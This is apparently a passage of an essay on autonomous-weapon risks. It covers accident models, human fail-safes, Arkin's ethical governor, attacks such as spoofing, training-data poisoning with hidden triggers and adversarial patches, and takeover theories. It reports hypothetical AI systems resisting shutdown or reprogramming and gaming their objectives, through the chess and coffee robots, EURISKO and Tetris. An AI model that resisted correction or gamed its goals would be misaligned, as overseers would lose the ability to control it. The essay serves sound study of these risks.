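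These three accidents support the two theories unequally. White's death fits Perrow's pattern best, because interference, a new safety rule and an old firing mode combined in a way that the officer giving the order did not see. The Tornado fits it less well, because exercises had already exposed the poor identification equipment, and one of the Army's own investigators told Hawley that his 1992 paper had "predicted everything". The South African gun had a broken pin, and a warning from the manufacturer might have prevented the accident. Better discipline would probably have prevented two of the three. Perrow's point still holds, because even a very disciplined army would have some accidents and would need to consider how bad one could get.

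### From one failure to many

An accident with a remotely piloted or crewed weapon usually causes a few deaths. Scharre argued in 2016 that autonomy makes accidents larger, even where it makes them less likely. He was writing about weapons that, in his words, "generally do not exist". That description is out of date, because autonomous drones have now killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*.

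Scharre's central idea is damage potential, the amount of harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it. This depends partly on the inherent hazard of the weapon and its surroundings. A drone with heavy bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that attacks people is more hazardous to civilians than one that attacks radars. Damage potential also depends on the time between failure and correction, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, which Scharre calls magazine depth, and how far it can travel. Finally, an army has to count all the identical weapons in use at the time, because they run the same software and are likely to share its flaws.

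Scharre gives no formula, but a simple one captures most of this:

wrong attacks = units × the smallest of (munitions per unit, delay ÷ time per attack, wrong targets within reach)

Suppose an army has 50 identical drones, each with 8 munitions. These numbers and those in the table below are invented. Each drone can make one attack every 10 seconds, and the operators need two minutes to notice a fault and stop the drones. A software update makes every drone classify friendly trucks as enemy ones, and there are plenty of trucks. In two minutes each drone has time for 120 ÷ 10 = 12 attacks, but it runs out of munitions after 8. The fleet makes 50 × 8 = 400 wrong attacks and finishes 40 seconds before the operators can stop it.

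If the same drones wait for approval, and each operator sees the first mistake and refuses the next request, there are still 50 wrong attacks, one per drone. There are fewer if the first operator to notice can warn the others.

| Change to the example | Wrong attacks per drone | Wrong attacks by the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| None: no approval, two-minute delay, 8 munitions | 8 | 400 |
| Operators stop the drones after 30 seconds | 3 | 150 |
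| Each drone carries 4 munitions | 4 | 200 |
| Each drone carries 20 munitions | 12 | 600 |
| Operators approve each attack and stop after one mistake | 1 | 50 |
| Operators approve every request for two minutes without checking | 8 | 400 |

Cutting the delay from two minutes to 90 seconds would make no difference in this example, since the drones would already be empty. The last row matters more, because a person who approves everything adds no protection, and the Patriot crews' training had pushed them toward doing that.

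Scharre argues that soldiers err in different ways, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. A shared bug or a hacker, however, could make many autonomous weapons fail together and cause the mass fratricide he warns of. I am less confident that people's mistakes will differ when they are all looking at the same kind of screen, because two Patriot batteries mistook the same jet for a missile.

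A weapon with little ammunition can still cause a serious accident. The Russian drone that reached Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was built to recognise propane tanks at a petrol station. By the formula, its damage potential was a single attack, but it missed the tanks, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby, according to Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*. Investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, so nobody could have called it off.

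### What testing, limits and people can do

Each term in the model corresponds to a safeguard. Testing makes failure less likely. Limits on ammunition, flying time and area reduce what a failing weapon can reach, and a person who can halt it shortens the delay.

Testing works best against faults that somebody can imagine. In 2007 the computers on eight F-22 fighters failed when the aircraft crossed the international date line on the way to their first Pacific deployment. Tests had not revealed how the software would behave there. Large programs also contain many ordinary errors. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest of those rates would leave more than 2,000 errors.

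Nor can testers try every situation. If a weapon's behaviour depended on only 50 yes-or-no conditions, there would be 2⁵⁰ combinations, roughly a million billion. A simulator that tried a million every second would need about 36 years. Testers have to sample instead, and rare errors demand enormous samples. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon errs less than once in 10,000 encounters, they would need about 30,000 trials without a single error:

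0.9999³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Even an error rate of one in 10,000 may be too high. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in Iraq. At that rate, two million encounters would produce 200 wrong attacks. The trials would also have to resemble wartime conditions, and they seldom do for long.

Organisations are bad at judging such small risks even with good data. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one, but it lost *Columbia* fewer than a hundred missions after *Challenger*.

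Limits on time and area are cruder but in some ways more dependable, because they work even if no one predicted the fault. A missile that flies for four minutes can't hit something two hours' flight away. But a boundary protects only the people outside it. The maker of the drones used near Bakhmut told reporters that "everything will be dead" in the area the operators select. The operators therefore have to be right about who is in that area, and their judgment has to remain correct until the drones arrive.

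Scharre's most important safeguard is a person who can halt the weapon, a role he calls the fail-safe. He distinguishes it from two other roles that the same person often fills: the essential operator, without whom the weapon can't hit anything, and the moral agent, who judges whether an attack is worth the harm. In 1999 an American crew over Serbia was steering a missile towards what was supposed to be a radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened to show the outline of a church, and they steered the missile into an empty field. The crew was filling all three roles, but automation could have taken over the steering and left them the other two.

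Scharre compares the fail-safe with the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices drop too fast. By requiring a decision before each attack, the army loosens the coupling between one error and the next. He credits people with doing this in Iraq, where they did not save the Tornado or the F/A-18 but could stop the Patriots afterwards. That seems right, although it took two accidents before the Air Force removed the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This practically removed them from the war, as Hawley notes, but luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

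People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When a machine is right day after day, its operators stop checking it and begin to accept whatever it recommends, which psychologists call automation bias. They also lose the skills needed to take over, so they are slow to understand what has gone wrong. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. The Army now includes false alarms in its training and accepts that the Patriot can be wrong, but Hawley was still seeing similar mistakes in tests in 2017, especially when events did not go as planned.

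Speed makes these problems worse. Scharre compares human supervision of a fast weapon to sitting inattentively behind the wheel of a self-driving car at motorway speed, where the steering wheel gives only an illusion of control. More than thirty countries nevertheless rely on supervised weapons like the Phalanx to defend against missile barrages. Scharre accepts these more readily than he accepts roaming drones, because their crews sit beside them and can disconnect them by hand, and because they target missiles or vehicles rather than people.

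Designers have to decide in advance what a drone may do if it loses its radio link. They can limit it to targets that people have already approved (Scharre's "fail-safe" setting), let it shoot back if attacked ("fail-dangerous") or let it look for new targets by itself ("fail-deadly"). The last setting makes a supervised weapon fully autonomous at a time when nobody can correct it.

The best-known success of a human fail-safe shows that the role requires a reason for doubt that does not come from the system being checked. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, had lost most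 of its access to outside information and had been taught to fire early.

### Rules inside the machine

Ronald Arkin answered these worries by pointing out that soldiers also kill the wrong people, sometimes deliberately. He often cited a US Army mental-health survey from Iraq in 2006, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. He argued that a robot would not act out of anger, fear or revenge, and that because it need not protect itself, it could hold its fire until it was more certain of the target. He expected robots to break the laws of war less often than people do, though not to be perfect.

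To achieve this he designed an "ethical governor", with money from the US Army. The name comes from the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed within safe bounds. Arkin's governor is a separate piece of software between the part of the robot that decides what to do and the weapon itself. It works in this order:

1. The robot's ordinary control software proposes an action. If the action involves lethal force, the governor intercepts it.
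2. The governor gathers what the robot knows about the target and its surroundings, and puts this into logical statements that it can compare with rules.
3. It checks the forbidding constraints, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the action would violate any of them, the governor suppresses it.
4. It checks the obliging constraints, such as an order to attack a certain kind of target. If none applies, it suppresses the action too. The absence of a prohibition is therefore not enough.
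5. It looks for a weapon and a way of using it that would achieve the aim with acceptable harm to civilians. If it finds none, it suppresses the action. Otherwise it releases the weapon.

One of Arkin's simulations drew on an event in 2006, when American forces in Afghanistan watched a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral and held their fire because the men were in a cemetery. In the simulation, the control software proposes an attack, the governor finds a rule that protects cemeteries, and the drone does not fire. If the rules allowed an attack where the men were, and the drone had orders to attack them, the governor would then weigh the likely harm to civilians.

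The governor is a useful safeguard against malfunction because it adds a second check, does nothing by default, and follows rules that engineers can inspect. Its weakness is in the second step, where it has to accept the robot's description of the world. Sharkey objected early on that no sensor could reliably tell a civilian from a combatant, or recognise someone who was wounded or trying to surrender. If the Patriot that shot down the Tornado had had a governor, it would have released the shot, as the crew did, because both would have relied on the same wrong label. The proposed action was to shoot down an anti-radiation missile, which no law forbids and an order to defend the battery would require, and there would have been no civilians near a missile in the night sky. A governor with its own sensors would do better, but only if they did not fail in the same conditions.

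It could not have helped at Lohatla either, because the fault there was mechanical and lay beyond the point where any software could block a decision.

The fifth step raises another objection. The law of war prohibits attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, but armies have no common unit for measuring the two. A programmer therefore has to choose numbers, which every copy of the governor then applies. Arkin could fairly reply that officers make the same judgement under fire, with less time and no record of their reasoning. But an officer can notice when the rules didn't anticipate a situation, as with the crew over Serbia, who had no instruction about a church at those coordinates.

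Cases of human error do not settle the debate, because both sides can cite them. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) begins with an American platoon twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan and uses the incident to argue for human judgment. Arkin would count the same incident as evidence for autonomous weapons.

Scharre's analysis is compatible with much of what Arkin expects. It assumes that an autonomous weapon usually obeys the law, and asks what happens when it fails. A lower average rate of wrongful attacks can go together with a much worse accident. Suppose that each of 50 human crews makes one wrong attack every thousand days, and that a fleet of 50 drones has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of the fault that causes 400 wrong attacks (these numbers are invented too):

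Crews: 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 wrong attacks a day

Drones: 0.0001 × 400 = 0.04 wrong attacks a day

The drones do less harm on average, and they would pass the test proposed by Lin and colleagues, which is to make no more mistakes than a typical soldier. But the crews make one mistake about every twenty days, which gives their commanders a chance to learn from them, while the drones might run for 27 years without an error and then make 400 in 80 seconds.

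## Adversarial capture: hacking, deception and theft

An enemy who discovered the fault in those 50 drones could trigger it during an offensive, when all of them were flying above their own army's trucks, rather than wait 27 years for it to occur. There are five main routes to adversarial capture, and some leave the owners nominally in control.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What the weapon then does | Main safeguard |
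|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure and reprogramming | A downed or stolen weapon and time in a workshop | Runs the attacker's software | Anti-tamper hardware |
| Remote takeover | Access to the radio link or control station, and a way to pass as the operator | Carries out the attacker's orders | Authentication of every order |
| Spoofing of sensors or navigation | A transmitter or a printed pattern near the weapon | Carries out its owners' orders in the wrong place or on the wrong target | Independent sensors, signals that outsiders cannot forge, testing against an active opponent |
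| Tampering before delivery | Access to a supplier, a software update or the training data | Works normally until a trigger appears | Checks on suppliers, parts and data |
| Misuse by an insider | A valid login and a motive | Carries out a properly issued order that nobody should have given | Two-person rules and records of who did what |

An attacker can combine these routes. In the story of the burnt trucks, the enemy took apart a crashed drone to learn how to deceive the other drones.

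### Seizing the weapon or its controls

Armies that use many drones lose many, and some come down intact. An engineer who recovers one can study how it navigates, copy any secret keys it stores and try to replace its software. Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher at the University of Texas, told Congress that minor changes to a drone's autopilot could switch off its geofencing, the built-in limits on where it may fly. According to UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Wired Article on Drone Defenses*, he added that the same attacker could make the drone ignore radio commands. His testimony concerned civilian drones, for which good open-source software exists, and military software should be harder to change. On an armed drone, though, these changes could let the weapon leave its permitted area and prevent anyone from recalling it.

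Anti-tamper hardware, which American policy also requires, slows this work. The weapon can erase its keys when someone opens the case, and its processor can be set to run only programs that carry the manufacturer's digital signature. An enemy that has captured several drones can ruin a few while looking for a way around these measures and still have others to study. Giving each drone its own keys therefore helps, because keys taken from one will not work on the rest.

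An attacker can take over a weapon remotely without recovering any wreckage, but has to send orders that the weapon accepts. Authentication is meant to stop forged orders. The control station uses a secret key to compute a short code from each order. The weapon, which holds a matching key, repeats the calculation and rejects any order whose code is wrong. Numbering the orders stops an enemy from recording a genuine one and replaying it later. Encryption, by contrast, keeps outsiders from reading the traffic.

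In the best-known early "hack" of American drones, militants in Iraq intercepted live video, but there was no evidence that they could control the drones. A defence official confirmed the interceptions in December 2009, according to *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009). The militants had used SkyGrabber, a $25.95 program designed to pick up music and films. IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* reports that American forces found intercepted video on a militant's laptop in December 2008 and found more in July 2009. Officials had known since the 1990s that the video was unencrypted, but they assumed that adversaries could not exploit it.

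*Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (De Luce, 2009) reports that members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff discussed the unencrypted link in 2004 and 2005. Their main concern was that Russia or China might intercept the video, alter it and feed it to commanders in the field. Senior officers dismissed the idea. Altered video could defeat even a semi-autonomous weapon that hit exactly what its operator chose, because the operator would be approving each attack on the evidence of a false picture.

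Autonomy makes an intruder's job easier in one respect. To use a remotely piloted drone, an attacker has to replicate its controls, as Scharre pointed out in Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*. With an autonomous weapon, the attacker need only change the general instructions, such as the area to search or the kind of target, which the weapon then carries out itself.

### Insiders, suppliers and a virus in Nevada

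In September 2011 the US Air Force found malware at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews remotely fly Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan and elsewhere. Wired, which broke the story, reported a virus that recorded the crews' keystrokes and was proving hard to remove, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Predator to Prey?*. The Air Force disputed this in a statement carried as Dark Reading's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011). It called the program a credential stealer, a common type of malware that collects login details, and "more of a nuisance than an operational threat". The infected computers supported drone missions but were separate from the system pilots use to fly. The accounts disagree about what the program did, but neither describes any loss of control over a drone.

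The infected network was stand-alone, which should have protected it from anything on the internet. But the Air Force found the malware on portable hard drives that it had approved for moving information between systems, so staff could have carried it in while following the rules.

A disloyal operator does not need malware, and authentication offers no protection because the login is genuine. The usual safeguard is a two-person rule, which requires two people to act separately and which armed forces have long applied to nuclear weapons. The rule is at least as important for software updates as for firing, since an engineer who can send an update to a whole fleet could do more harm than any single operator. It also helps against stolen passwords, because a thief would need two people's passwords. It does little against two people who conspire, or against the rogue officer whom Lin and colleagues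 worried about, if that officer's subordinates obey.

An attacker can also tamper with a weapon before the army receives it, through a component, an update or the images used to train its software. The American standards agency NIST (2025) lists data poisoning, the corruption of training data, among the main kinds of attack on machine learning. Suppose an enemy slips a few hundred photographs into a training set, showing supply trucks with a small yellow triangle on the roof, all labelled "enemy tank". The finished software recognises ordinary vehicles as well as it would have without them, but when an agent sticks yellow triangles on the army's own trucks months later, it identifies them as enemy tanks.

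Normal testing would not catch this, even with the 30,000 faultless trials that could establish a low error rate, because none of the test images would contain the triangle. The army has to find out where its data and parts came from and who handled them, and look for signs of tampering. *AutoDetect* (2025) proposes a method for detecting poisoned object-recognition systems in military use. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. An autoencoder usually rebuilds images less accurately when they differ from those it learned from, which can help to identify altered ones.

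### The drone that landed in Iran

In early December 2011 the CIA lost an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed stealth drone. Iran soon showed it on television, apparently almost whole, with a dent in the left wing and anti-American banners hiding the underside. The US government acknowledged the loss and asked for the drone back. How it came down is still disputed.

The fullest version of Iran's claim comes from an unnamed engineer quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. According to the engineer, Iranian specialists first jammed the drone's communications, which made it switch to autopilot. They then fed it false GPS positions, so it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. The landing site differed from the base by a few metres in altitude, which supposedly explained the damage to the drone's underside. The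 engineer also said Iran had developed the technique by taking apart simpler American drones it had captured or shot down.

American officials blamed a malfunction. One dismissed Iran's claim as "ludicrous" in Fox News' *Iran Hijacked Spy Drone With GPS Hack? 'Ridiculous,' Official Says*, and an aviation analyst told the same outlet that the drone might have run out of fuel. Other engineers objected that the RQ-170 steers mainly by inertial navigation, which tracks the aircraft's own movements and so uses no outside signal that could be faked. But officials struggled to explain how a drone that had failed at high altitude could reach the ground in such good condition. Some said that it had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled it for the cameras. Wired, quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *WIRED* (2011), concluded that spoofing was possible but "way harder to do" than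 Iran suggested.

It is established that the United States lost control of the drone and that Iran obtained it. The claim that Iran spoofed it rests largely on an anonymous source from the Iranian side, which wanted the credit, while the denials came from officials who also had a reputation to protect. Either a fault or an enemy could have sent the drone into Iran, and the cause could not be determined from the airframe shown on television.

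Six months later Humphreys and colleagues showed that part of the method works. They flew an $80,000 helicopter drone at White Sands in New Mexico and, from a hilltop less than a kilometre away, transmitted counterfeit GPS signals that lined up with the real ones at the drone's antenna, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*. They then raised the power until the drone's receiver followed the counterfeit signals. When they made the drone's calculated position drift upwards, the autopilot descended to compensate, and a safety pilot had to take over just before it would have hit the ground.

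This fell far short of landing a stealth aircraft at a chosen spot. GPS World's *Letter to the Editor* questioned the alarm over the test, in which the team had spoofed only the drone's height. The drone also used civil GPS, which is unencrypted and has no authentication, as Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* explains, whereas military GPS is encrypted. Humphreys (2012), in *Taking It to the House*, told Congress that no defence against spoofing is foolproof but that affordable ones would make it much harder. One is adding a cryptographic signature to the GPS signal, and another is fitting several antennas, which can reveal that the supposed satellite signals all come from the same place.

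### Images made to mislead

Many newer weapons recognise targets with image classifiers, which use the brightness of each pixel to calculate a score for each category. Ordinary errors happen by chance, for example when snow on a truck makes its image resemble the wrong training examples. An attacker who knows the software can calculate whether lightening or darkening each pixel would lower the score for "truck", and then change every pixel accordingly.

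A simplified classifier shows how much this matters. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If every pixel becomes one unit lighter or darker at random, most of the changes cancel out:

typical random shift in the score: 0.01 × √10,000 = 1

If an attacker chooses the direction for each pixel, nothing cancels:

chosen shift in the score: 0.01 × 10,000 = 100

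Suppose the truck's score is 20 points above the threshold. Random changes would almost never close that gap, because they typically shift the score by only one point. The attacker can close it by changing each pixel by a fifth of a unit. Real networks are more complicated but have a similar weakness, so a classifier could pass a million tests with random disturbances and still fail on the first image designed to defeat it.

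Outside the laboratory, an attacker can seldom edit the camera's pixels and has to print or paint a pattern for it to photograph, which can make the attack much less effective. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed patterns to hide cars from a detector whose workings they knew completely. In simulation, strips laid around the car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by about 86 per cent. With real cars, a poster of about one square metre on the roof worked better, cutting the detector's score by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths.

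Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, had much less success. They allowed for the inks of a particular printer, the size of a vehicle's flat panels and the detail that a camera loses at altitude. Because almost anything stuck to a roof can confuse a detector a little, they also compared each decal with a control of the same size. In simulation, their decals raised the failure rate of four detectors by at most 2.6 percentage points more than the controls did. A different measure in their simulations suggested a success rate of about 12 per cent. They detected no effect in a physical trial with printed decals, but that trial could only rule out success rates above about 13 per cent, so it does not show that the attack fails.

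Some of the gap may come from how much the attackers knew about the models. Shrestha and colleagues designed their decals with access to two models and also tried them on others, while Woo and Lee attacked the same model they had studied. An enemy who recovered a drone with its software intact could also study the model before attacking it.

Black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle or robot that uses cameras to gauge distance misjudge how far away an obstacle is, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026).

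Some deceptions involve no false data. If a weapon always reacts to an event in the same way, an enemy can stage the event to trigger the reaction. Scharre calls this behavioural hacking. His example is the stock market crash of 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. American prosecutors later charged a London trader with using trading algorithms to manipulate the market, though researchers disagree about how much his trading contributed to the crash. Similarly, if a drone automatically shoots back, an enemy who wants a building destroyed might shoot at the drone from beside that building. Authentication would not help, because every signal the drone received would be genuine.

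### Testing against an opponent

Civilian researchers increasingly include an attacker in their tests. Measuring accuracy on ordinary road images does not account for one. *AdROD* (2026), which proposes a defence for the cameras of self-driving cars, considers a weak attacker who has studied only the undefended software and a strong one who knows the whole defence except for the random numbers it draws as it runs. The strong attacker reflects an old rule of cryptography, to assume that the enemy knows the system.

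Armed forces are at an earlier stage. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme to test military AI against attack. DARPA's *SABER* acknowledges that researchers have mostly tried their attacks in controlled conditions, that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, and that the battlefield risks "remain largely unknown". The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that there is no well-developed way to check the systems already in use.

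SABER is assembling a red team, a group that plays the enemy. The team is due to spend nine months attacking driverless ground vehicles and then nine attacking drones, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. In the same article, Bastian complains that people concentrate too much on the AI model, when an attacker could also target the surroundings, the sensors, the data or the communication links. The red team has to consider several sensors together, since the ground vehicle has cameras and laser ranging, and the drone has both normal and thermal cameras. DARPA also varies how much it tells the team about the target, to find out how much an enemy gains from inside knowledge. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for this work in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial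 intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The programme lasts two years, so its main results are probably still to come.

### Failures that somebody chooses

Military writers have often treated enemy interference as a kind of bad luck. Hilliker (2010), in *Should We Turn the Robots Loose?*, a US Navy officer's paper for the Naval War College, warned that robots "can be spoofed or manipulated". But it listed enemy jamming alongside coding errors as a source of "friction", the Prussian theorist Clausewitz's word for the many small things that go wrong in war. (It also blamed a software glitch for the South African gun accident, two years after the board of inquiry had cleared the software.)

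Coding errors do behave like friction, because they strike without regard to anyone's plans. Take 1,000 drones that each fly one mission a day, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a wrong target on each mission. If the failures are independent, the army can expect

1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 wrong attacks a day

or about one every ten days. The chance that ten or more drones fail on the same day is about 1 in 40 million billion. Now suppose that the enemy has found a pattern that misleads nine drones in ten, and displays it wherever they fly on the morning of an offensive:

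1,000 × 0.9 = 900 wrong attacks that day

The drones and their test record are the same. The 1 in 10,000 figure measured how often the drones came across something confusing by chance, but that morning the enemy made sure that every drone encountered something confusing.

The only uncertainty left in the second calculation is whether the enemy has a pattern that works. If the chance of that is 1 in 100, so is the chance of the disaster, and flying more missions without an error does not reduce it. Buying more drones of the same type makes the disaster larger, although Scharre's limits on ammunition and range would still cap its size.

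Using several kinds of software and sensor across the fleet helps more, because the enemy then has to find several tricks and make them work at the same time. Human soldiers add variety too. Scharre points out that soldiers who heard a radio order to attack friendly forces might well ignore it as a clumsy ruse, while a weapon that received a valid order of that kind would have no basis for rejecting it.

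The example assumes an unusually effective trick. Few tricks would work on nine drones in ten, and printed patterns have so far worked less well outdoors than on a screen. Using a trick also tends to reveal it, and the army can then change the software. This gives the enemy a reason to save the trick until it will do the most damage, so a fleet's long record without a successful attack is only weak evidence that nobody knows how to carry one out.

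## Goal-directed betrayal: from robot revolt to badly specified goals

In May 2009, when a new *Terminator* film was in cinemas, the online magazine Slate asked the American security scholar P. W. Singer whether its plot could come true. In the films, a military computer network called Skynet becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war when its frightened owners try to take it offline, and hunts the survivors with robots. No hacker or foreign power is involved. Singer had just published *Wired for War*, a book about the robots that American forces were buying in large numbers. In *The 3 Laws May Not Be Enough To Guide Robot Warriors* (2009), an interview about the book, he did not expect a revolt any time soon. But his book had a chapter on the subject, and he noted that some human-rights experts had cited *Terminator* and *Robocop* to him alongside the Geneva Conventions.

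### Singer's four conditions

Singer thought a machine takeover would require four things at once. Gizmodo's *Why the Terminator Uprising (Probably) Won’t Ever Happen* lists them: the machines have a drive for survival or power, they can manage without people, people have left out any working fail-safe, and all this comes as a surprise. In his Slate article *Gaming the Robot Revolution* (2009), Singer replaced surprise with greater-than-human intelligence that lacked empathy or ethics.

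The list works as an early threat model. Every condition on it is necessary for disaster, so blocking any one of them should prevent the disaster. Singer did not set out the matching safeguards, but they are easy to infer from the conditions.

| Condition | Safeguard it implies | Singer's view of practice in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| A drive for survival or power | Leave it out of the design | Armies work against it, because they buy robots to lose them instead of soldiers |
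| Independence from humans | Keep people in charge of fuel, repairs and production | Every robot still needs people, though this could change |
| No working fail-safe | An off-switch that the machine cannot get round | People who grew up on *Terminator* should want one, but an enemy could use a switch that is too easy to reach |
| Surprise | Watch each advance and object early | Someone would push back at each stage, unless progress became too fast to follow |

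Singer was most confident about the first condition. The army used small robots against roadside bombs because, as an officer told him, when a robot dies "you don't have to write a letter to its mother". Giving such a robot a survival instinct would defeat the purpose of buying it. On the second condition, his only evidence was the technology of the day. The Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, could fly 3,000 miles, stay up for 24 hours and land by itself, but people still had to refuel it.

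An off-switch is less reassuring on a military robot, because an enemy could use it too. Singer remarked that nobody would want a robot to reach Osama bin Laden only for him to turn it off. He also conceded that a sufficiently intelligent machine might find a way past every barrier, as Skynet does by tricking and blackmailing people. In that case, intelligence would be enough to meet several of the four conditions, so they are not independent.

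Singer's conditions also describe a takeover of the world, which is a much larger event than a betrayal. The drone that burned its own army's relay truck needed one tank of fuel and no factory. For a betrayal that small, only the fail-safe and perhaps surprise matter, along with some reason for the machine to resist. Singer assumed that somebody would have to build in that reason as an instinct.

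### A motive without a will to power

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already disputed that assumption. In March 2008 he spoke at an AI conference in Memphis where Ronald Arkin had discussed the ethics of military robots and suggested that some listeners might wish he were talking about chess machines instead. Omohundro (2009) replied in *AGI-08 Talk* that even a chess robot could be dangerous. If it chose whatever actions would win it the most games, it would try to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because an unplugged robot wins no games. It would do this even if nobody had programmed it to fear death. For similar reasons, he expected such a robot to copy itself onto other machines and take resources, "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

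Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the argument its standard form in two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might have no goal except counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals help with nearly all final ones. Examples are staying in operation and keeping the final goal unchanged, because a machine whose goal somebody rewrites will stop working towards the old one. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drives" for these intermediate goals, pointing out that people file their tax returns without feeling a drive to do so.

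That remark explains why Singer's first safeguard fails. Designers can leave out a survival instinct, but any goal that takes time to achieve gives a robot a reason to stay switched on. Building robots to be expendable, as armies do, doesn't solve the problem. Bostrom noted that an artificial agent need not value its own survival, and a drone that scores points by diving into a radar has no reason to survive the dive. But it does have a reason to avoid a recall order ten minutes earlier. The prediction that robots will resist reprogramming is more awkward for an army, because the obvious repair after a betrayal is to correct the objective.

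The scope of the argument is still disputed. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested it by using decision theory to work out what rational agents would tend to choose if their desires were picked at random. He found that they would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their own desires, which supports part of Bostrom's claim. But these biases do not make such choices certain, and engineers do not pick a weapon's objectives at random.

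These ideas reached a much larger audience in 2014, the year of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. That April, Tucker (2014) explained Omohundro's work to defence readers in *Why There Will Be A Robot Uprising* and connected it with the Pentagon's plans for lethal autonomous systems. He quoted a passage in which the chess robot expects its roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, and so acquires "the subgoal of permanently stopping the roboticist".

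Stuart Russell shifted the emphasis to the people who write the objective. In a statement that year, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, he observed that a system told to optimise a few quantities will often push the others to extreme values. An army might score a drone on vehicles destroyed and fuel saved. If the score leaves out the distance to the nearest hospital, the software will reduce that distance to zero to save a litre of fuel. Russell compared this kind of mistake, known as goal misspecification, with the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for".

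Russell's best-known example shows how a harmless order can lead a robot to resist being switched off. Someone tells the robot to fetch coffee, and it disables its own off-switch because, in Russell's words, "you can’t fetch the coffee if you’re dead" (quoted in Future of Life Institute, *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*). In a later essay, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2022), Russell said that a very capable machine, combined with people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly, would be enough to create the problem, without the machine becoming conscious and inventing aims of its own.

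In 2016 Scharre confined the subject to a footnote, but two years later he gave it a chapter in a book. He was sceptical of the films, asking why Skynet, which attacks because people threaten its existence, should care about its existence. He also collected cases in which simple programs had scored well in ways their makers never intended. In the early 1980s the program EURISKO ranked the rules it invented for playing a game, and one rule reached the top score of 999 by finding other successful rules and listing itself as their author. In 2013 a programmer described software that had learned to pause *Tetris* just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost.

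Goal misspecification is therefore well documented, but neither program acted against anyone who tried to stop it, so both cases are malfunctions. Scharre concluded that a system could be dangerous if it could do harm, had goals that differed from people's intentions and did not respond to correction. General intelligence would increase the danger but was not required. Of the items on Singer's list, Scharre's conditions include only the failed off-switch, not the will to power, independence or surprise.

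The military's first serious discussions of the idea soon mixed it with other dangers. In *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, Eshelman and Derrick (2015) introduced readers of *Joint Force Quarterly*, an American military journal, to Omohundro and Bostrom. They argued that a machine needs no hostile intent to do harm, complained that US Cyber Command was fixated on human hackers, and recommended a Defense Department working group on goal-driven machines. But none of their examples of "adversarial technology" pursued a goal against its makers. People wrote Stuxnet and computer worms such as "I Love You" to do damage, and the Heartbleed security bug was a programming error.

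### General Selva's conundrum

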